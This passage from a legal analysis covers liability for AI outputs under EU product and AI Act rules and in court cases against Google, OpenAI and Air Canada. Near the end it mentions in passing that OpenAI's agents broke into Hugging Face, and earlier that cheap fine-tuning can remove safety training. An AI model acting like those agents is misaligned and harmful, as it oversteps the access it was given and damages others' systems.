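Warnings offer less protection. The European Parliament and Council state that a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe just by listing everything that might go wrong. It also can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. A "can make mistakes" notice under the chat window would therefore not defeat the parent's claim, although a court could reduce the compensation if the parent was also at fault.

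### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Product safety law may define what counts as substantial. Where it doesn't, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

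The pharmacy could meet both conditions if it fine-tuned a general model to recommend doses, but probably not if it only corrected the model's tendency to misread tables. The recitals exclude liability for repairs that involve no substantial modification, which reduces the legal risk of correcting someone else's model.

Someone who substantially modifies a product can still escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification didn't affect. This is easy to picture for a car with a new engine and old brakes, but a language model has no such separate parts. Even a small LoRA file can shift every number in the matrices it applies to. The best available evidence would be a side-by-side test of the original and modified models, but courts would still have to decide whether a fault found in both counts as an unaffected "part".

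The pharmacy could be liable even if it did not modify the model, because it is the manufacturer of the assistant. The developer is also liable if the model is a defective component that the pharmacy built into the assistant. The parent can claim the full amount from either of them, and whoever pays can try to recover a share from the other. If the developer is outside the EU, the parent can also claim from the company that imported the model, if there is one.

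### Whether open weights are exempt

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of ...". Choi accepts that legislatures could give donors limited protection of this kind. Publishing a model's weights is not enough to make it free and open-source software, or to place its development or supply outside a commercial activity.

The software must first be free and open source. The recitals describe this as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may run, copy, study, change and redistribute, but they don't mention weights or training data. The developer of a model with an Apache 2.0 licence could argue that it has published the running code and that everyone may change and share the weights. A claimant could reply, as the Open Source Initiative does, that people can't properly study a model without its training code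 and an account of its data. The case for Kimi K3 is weaker because its licence requires some companies to sign a separate agreement.

The supply must also be non-commercial. The directive counts even free supply as commercial if it happens in the course of business. Uploading software to an open repository counts as commercial supply only if the upload is part of a commercial activity. Supply by non-profit organisations is generally outside the rules, so Ai2 has a good case for excluding Olmo 3. Alibaba and Google would have a weaker case because they release open-weight models while selling AI services. A court might treat the free download separately from the paid services, but the link between them looks commercial.

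This second condition will probably exclude more open-weight models than the dispute over the meaning of "open source" will. If a developer meets both conditions, the injured person still has a claim. For example, if the pharmacy built its assistant on Olmo 3, the pharmacy, not Ai2, would be liable for Olmo's defects.

### The AI Act's exemption and the one-third test

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines open source differently. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, but exempts open-source models from some of them. A provider qualifies for the exemption if its licence lets people use, change and distribute the model and if it publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. It doesn't have to publish the training data or training code to qualify. A model could therefore count as open source under the Act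 but fail the Open Source Initiative's definition.

An exempt provider doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. It loses the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is

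calculations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would cross the line at about 16 trillion training tokens. Its licence would probably disqualify it anyway. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission took the view that a model isn't open source if some users need a separate commercial licence.

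Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification. Fixed thresholds apply if they can't find out how much computing power the original took. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so the test depends on the number of tokens. Ai2's dataset for Olmo 3 contains 5.9 trillion tokens, so someone would have to fine-tune the model on about 2 trillion more to become a provider. A city that fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each would use 5 million. A set of 40,000 examples, the number of prompts Perplexity used for R1 1776, would have to average about 50 million tokens per example to reach the threshold.

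The one-third test therefore excludes almost everyone who corrects a model. It measures how much compute a change used, while product liability depends on the change's effect. Fine-tuning that uses little compute can remove a model's safety training, so the pharmacy could be the manufacturer of a dangerous product without becoming the provider of a general-purpose model.

In 2026 the EU cut back the Act and delayed a core part of it through a package called the AI omnibus, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's original proposal for the package dealt mainly with high-risk systems and did not change the exemption for open-source general-purpose models. The one-third test is in the non-binding guidelines, which the Commission can revise without amending the Act.

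Neither rule decides who pays compensation. The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator, as a Munich court pointed out when it ruled on false statements by Google, but it doesn't entitle them to damages. Breaking one of the Act's rules can still matter in a product liability case if that rule is meant to protect against the damage that occurred. Fewer of these rules apply to exempt developers.

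### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

The Munich case concerned a publishing house and one of its companies. In January 2026, a search for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes above the search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested this search. The overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious practices, including subscription traps. The AI had mixed in information about unrelated companies and cited a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

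Their lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. Eight days after the first complaint, a search produced much the same text.

LG München I (2026), a regional court, held Google directly responsible. German courts normally treat a search engine as an intermediary that has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The judges found that this protection didn't apply, because the AI had written a new text with its own structure and claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to the public, and only Google could influence the algorithms. The judges added that the publishers couldn't have sued the linked websites over statements those websites had never made.

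Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a speaker is still liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it. They found that the overview carried no warning that it might be unreliable, and said it would be much less useful if people had to check every source. They did not decide whether Google's duty to check began only when someone complained, because the publishers had complained and Google still hadn't compared the text with its sources.

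The burden of proof also helped the publishers. Where a factual claim seriously damaged their reputation, Google had to show that it was probably true, and anonymous customer reviews weren't enough. The publishers lost on the less damaging claim that they worked with a particular debt collector, because they had the burden of proof on that claim.

The court issued an interim injunction that prohibits Google from repeating the listed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google doesn't have to pay damages. Its overview no longer contained the statements by the hearing, but the court issued the order anyway because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and the algorithms might produce the statements again.

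The judgment and *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) both give the date of the ruling as 28 May 2026. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported on 12 June that the court had ruled that day, possibly because the decision had only just become public. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling was not final.

A Berlin court took a different view on 1 June, in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. It treated AI search summaries as information from other websites, with Google providing only the technical framework. The law firm Grunecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that this view is closer to how such summaries work, and that the Munich approach could make companies remove too much. But the Munich judges had the better argument on the facts of their case, because a text that makes claims found on none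 of the other websites can't be a summary of them.

Both courts looked at the company that offered the answers to the public. The Munich reasoning would probably still apply to a search company that built a similar feature on somebody else's open-weight model, because the search company would have chosen the model, decided which pages to supply to it and published the result.

### Starbuck, Walters and the place of Gemma

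In the United States, Robby Starbuck is suing Google for defamation over 22 false statements that its AI allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including that he had been accused of raping a minor and that he had shot a man. He says he first alerted Google in December 2023, when its Bard chatbot linked him to a white supremacist. Google's legal department received two more letters from him in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 statements.

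On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She did not find Google liable. At this stage, a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether he could possibly win. Google accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory.

Starbuck has to show that other people received the statements. He relies partly on a reply generated by Google's AI, according to which it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could hardly call its AI a liar and then trust this number. Adams replied that the number might be true and that the parties could investigate it later. It will probably be weak evidence, since language models' output about themselves is unreliable and the number could also be made up.

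Because the parties treat Starbuck as a public figure, he must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were. His letters could help show this, but Google argued that he hadn't described what was in them or explained what it could have done about the problem. Adams found it possible that the letters had identified the same statements, and that the right people had read them and failed to act although they could have. At trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice.

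The judge names Gemma only once in the opinion, in her summary of Starbuck's complaint, where she describes the model as a "chatbot" that runs on Gemini. After that, she refers to all the products together as "Google AI". She doesn't mention that Gemma's weights are public or discuss copies that other people run, so the opinion gives no guidance on whether Google is liable for the output of a downloaded copy. A plaintiff in such a case would find it much harder to answer Google's question about what it could have done, because removing Gemma from AI Studio had no effect on existing copies.

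Google relied heavily on *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in OpenAI's favour on 19 May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights group. According to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese overview of such disputes, the court reasoned that the journalist hadn't believed the answer and that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken it as fact. It also found that Walters hadn't proved that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered harm.

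The Georgia court decided *Walters* after both sides had gathered evidence, including unchallenged expert testimony about the warnings that ChatGPT's users saw. No evidence showed that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. Adams had no comparable record of Google's warnings, so she postponed deciding what effect they had. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the test in *Walters*, doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

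The two decisions are therefore compatible. Walters lost, but the facts of his case may be unusual, since the only known reader was a journalist who doubted the answer. His case offers less protection to a developer that receives a specific complaint and lets its model keep producing the same statement.

Other disputes have ended or stalled without resolving the main question. According to 報新聞, Starbuck settled an earlier case against Meta in August 2025 and agreed to advise the company on political bias and false answers. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over an AI Overview that wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing the company. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a state court because Google had missed a deadline. As of mid-November, 報新聞 had found no reports of a ruling on the substance.

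### Air Canada's chatbot

The closest case to that of the benefits applicant is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt produced a screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

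Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the airline was responsible for its website, which included the chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

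Moffatt did not need to identify the model or explain why it made the mistake, and he recovered a purely financial loss. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It may not apply to public bodies, since many countries have special rules on when an authority must pay for wrong information. But its reasoning fits the benefits case well, because the city put the assistant on its own website and the woman had no more reason than Moffatt to suspect the answer was wrong.

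Businesses seem to be facing more claims of this kind. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making companies pay when chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy.

### Disclaimers, notice and control

The four decisions come from different legal systems and stages of a case, so their results aren't directly comparable. They do show what the judges considered important:

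| Decision | Disclaimers and the chance to check | Notice of the error | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, Google | No defence; the judges saw no warning in the overview | Google had received complaints and hadn't checked | Central: Google offered the AI and could influence it |
| *Starbuck* | Left for later | Could help to prove that Google knew | The judge assumed for now that staff could have acted |
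| *Walters* | Helped OpenAI | No evidence that anyone knew this answer would probably be false | Not the deciding issue |
| *Moffatt* | The correct page elsewhere on the site was no defence | Not needed | Central: the airline was responsible for its website |

Disclaimers helped most where the plaintiff had to prove that a reader was misled or that the company was at fault, and least where an organisation presented the answer as its own information. Notice looks like the safest basis for a claim over a repeated false statement, because a company that has received a specific complaint can no longer claim it did not know. Notice does not help someone like Moffatt, who learned that the answer was wrong only after he had relied on it.

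None of the four decisions depended on whether the model's weights were open or closed. In Munich and British Columbia, the judges held the website's operator responsible for what it showed the public. A company that builds a service on an open-weight model can expect the same treatment, and if it runs a downloaded copy, it may have no supplier to share the cost.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

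Courts expect more of professionals than of Moffatt. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers in New York submitted a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by the citations after the other side couldn't find them. The judge ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He saw nothing wrong in principle with using a reliable AI tool, but lawyers have a duty to make sure their filings are accurate. Judges in several countries have since disciplined other lawyers for the same mistake.

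The court held the lawyers responsible for checking ChatGPT's answer even though they could not inspect its weights. They could have checked it without access to the model by looking up the cases in a legal database, which would have taken minutes. A pharmacist who passed on the assistant's dose without looking at the table would be in a similar position, but the child's parent would not.

### The debate over new European rules

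In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that might have filled part of the gap left by the product liability rules. It covered claims based on fault, and would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. It applied to whatever kinds of damage national law recognised, which in some countries include purely financial loss. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

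The European Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026. According to Stanciuc, the centrist parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen are split. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist from Malta, called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, saying everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

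Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, opposed new rules. She argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Her side wants less regulation. The court decisions give some support to the case against new rules, since the Munich publishers obtained an injunction under ordinary German civil law. Product liability rules that cover software are also only now taking effect, and legislators could wait to see how well they work.

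The phone charger comparison fits the pharmacy's assistant, but the new directive already covers physical injury from defective software. The comparison is weak for the benefits applicant because her loss is purely financial. Kokalari's answer doesn't help her either, because the AI Act would let her complain to a regulator but wouldn't get her money back. The case for a new law is therefore strongest for people who lose money or opportunities because of a wrong answer and can't get the evidence to prove whose fault it was. Restoring the 2022 proposal would only partly help them. They would still have to show that someone was at fault, and the proposal's disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, which might not include an assistant that merely answers questions about benefits.
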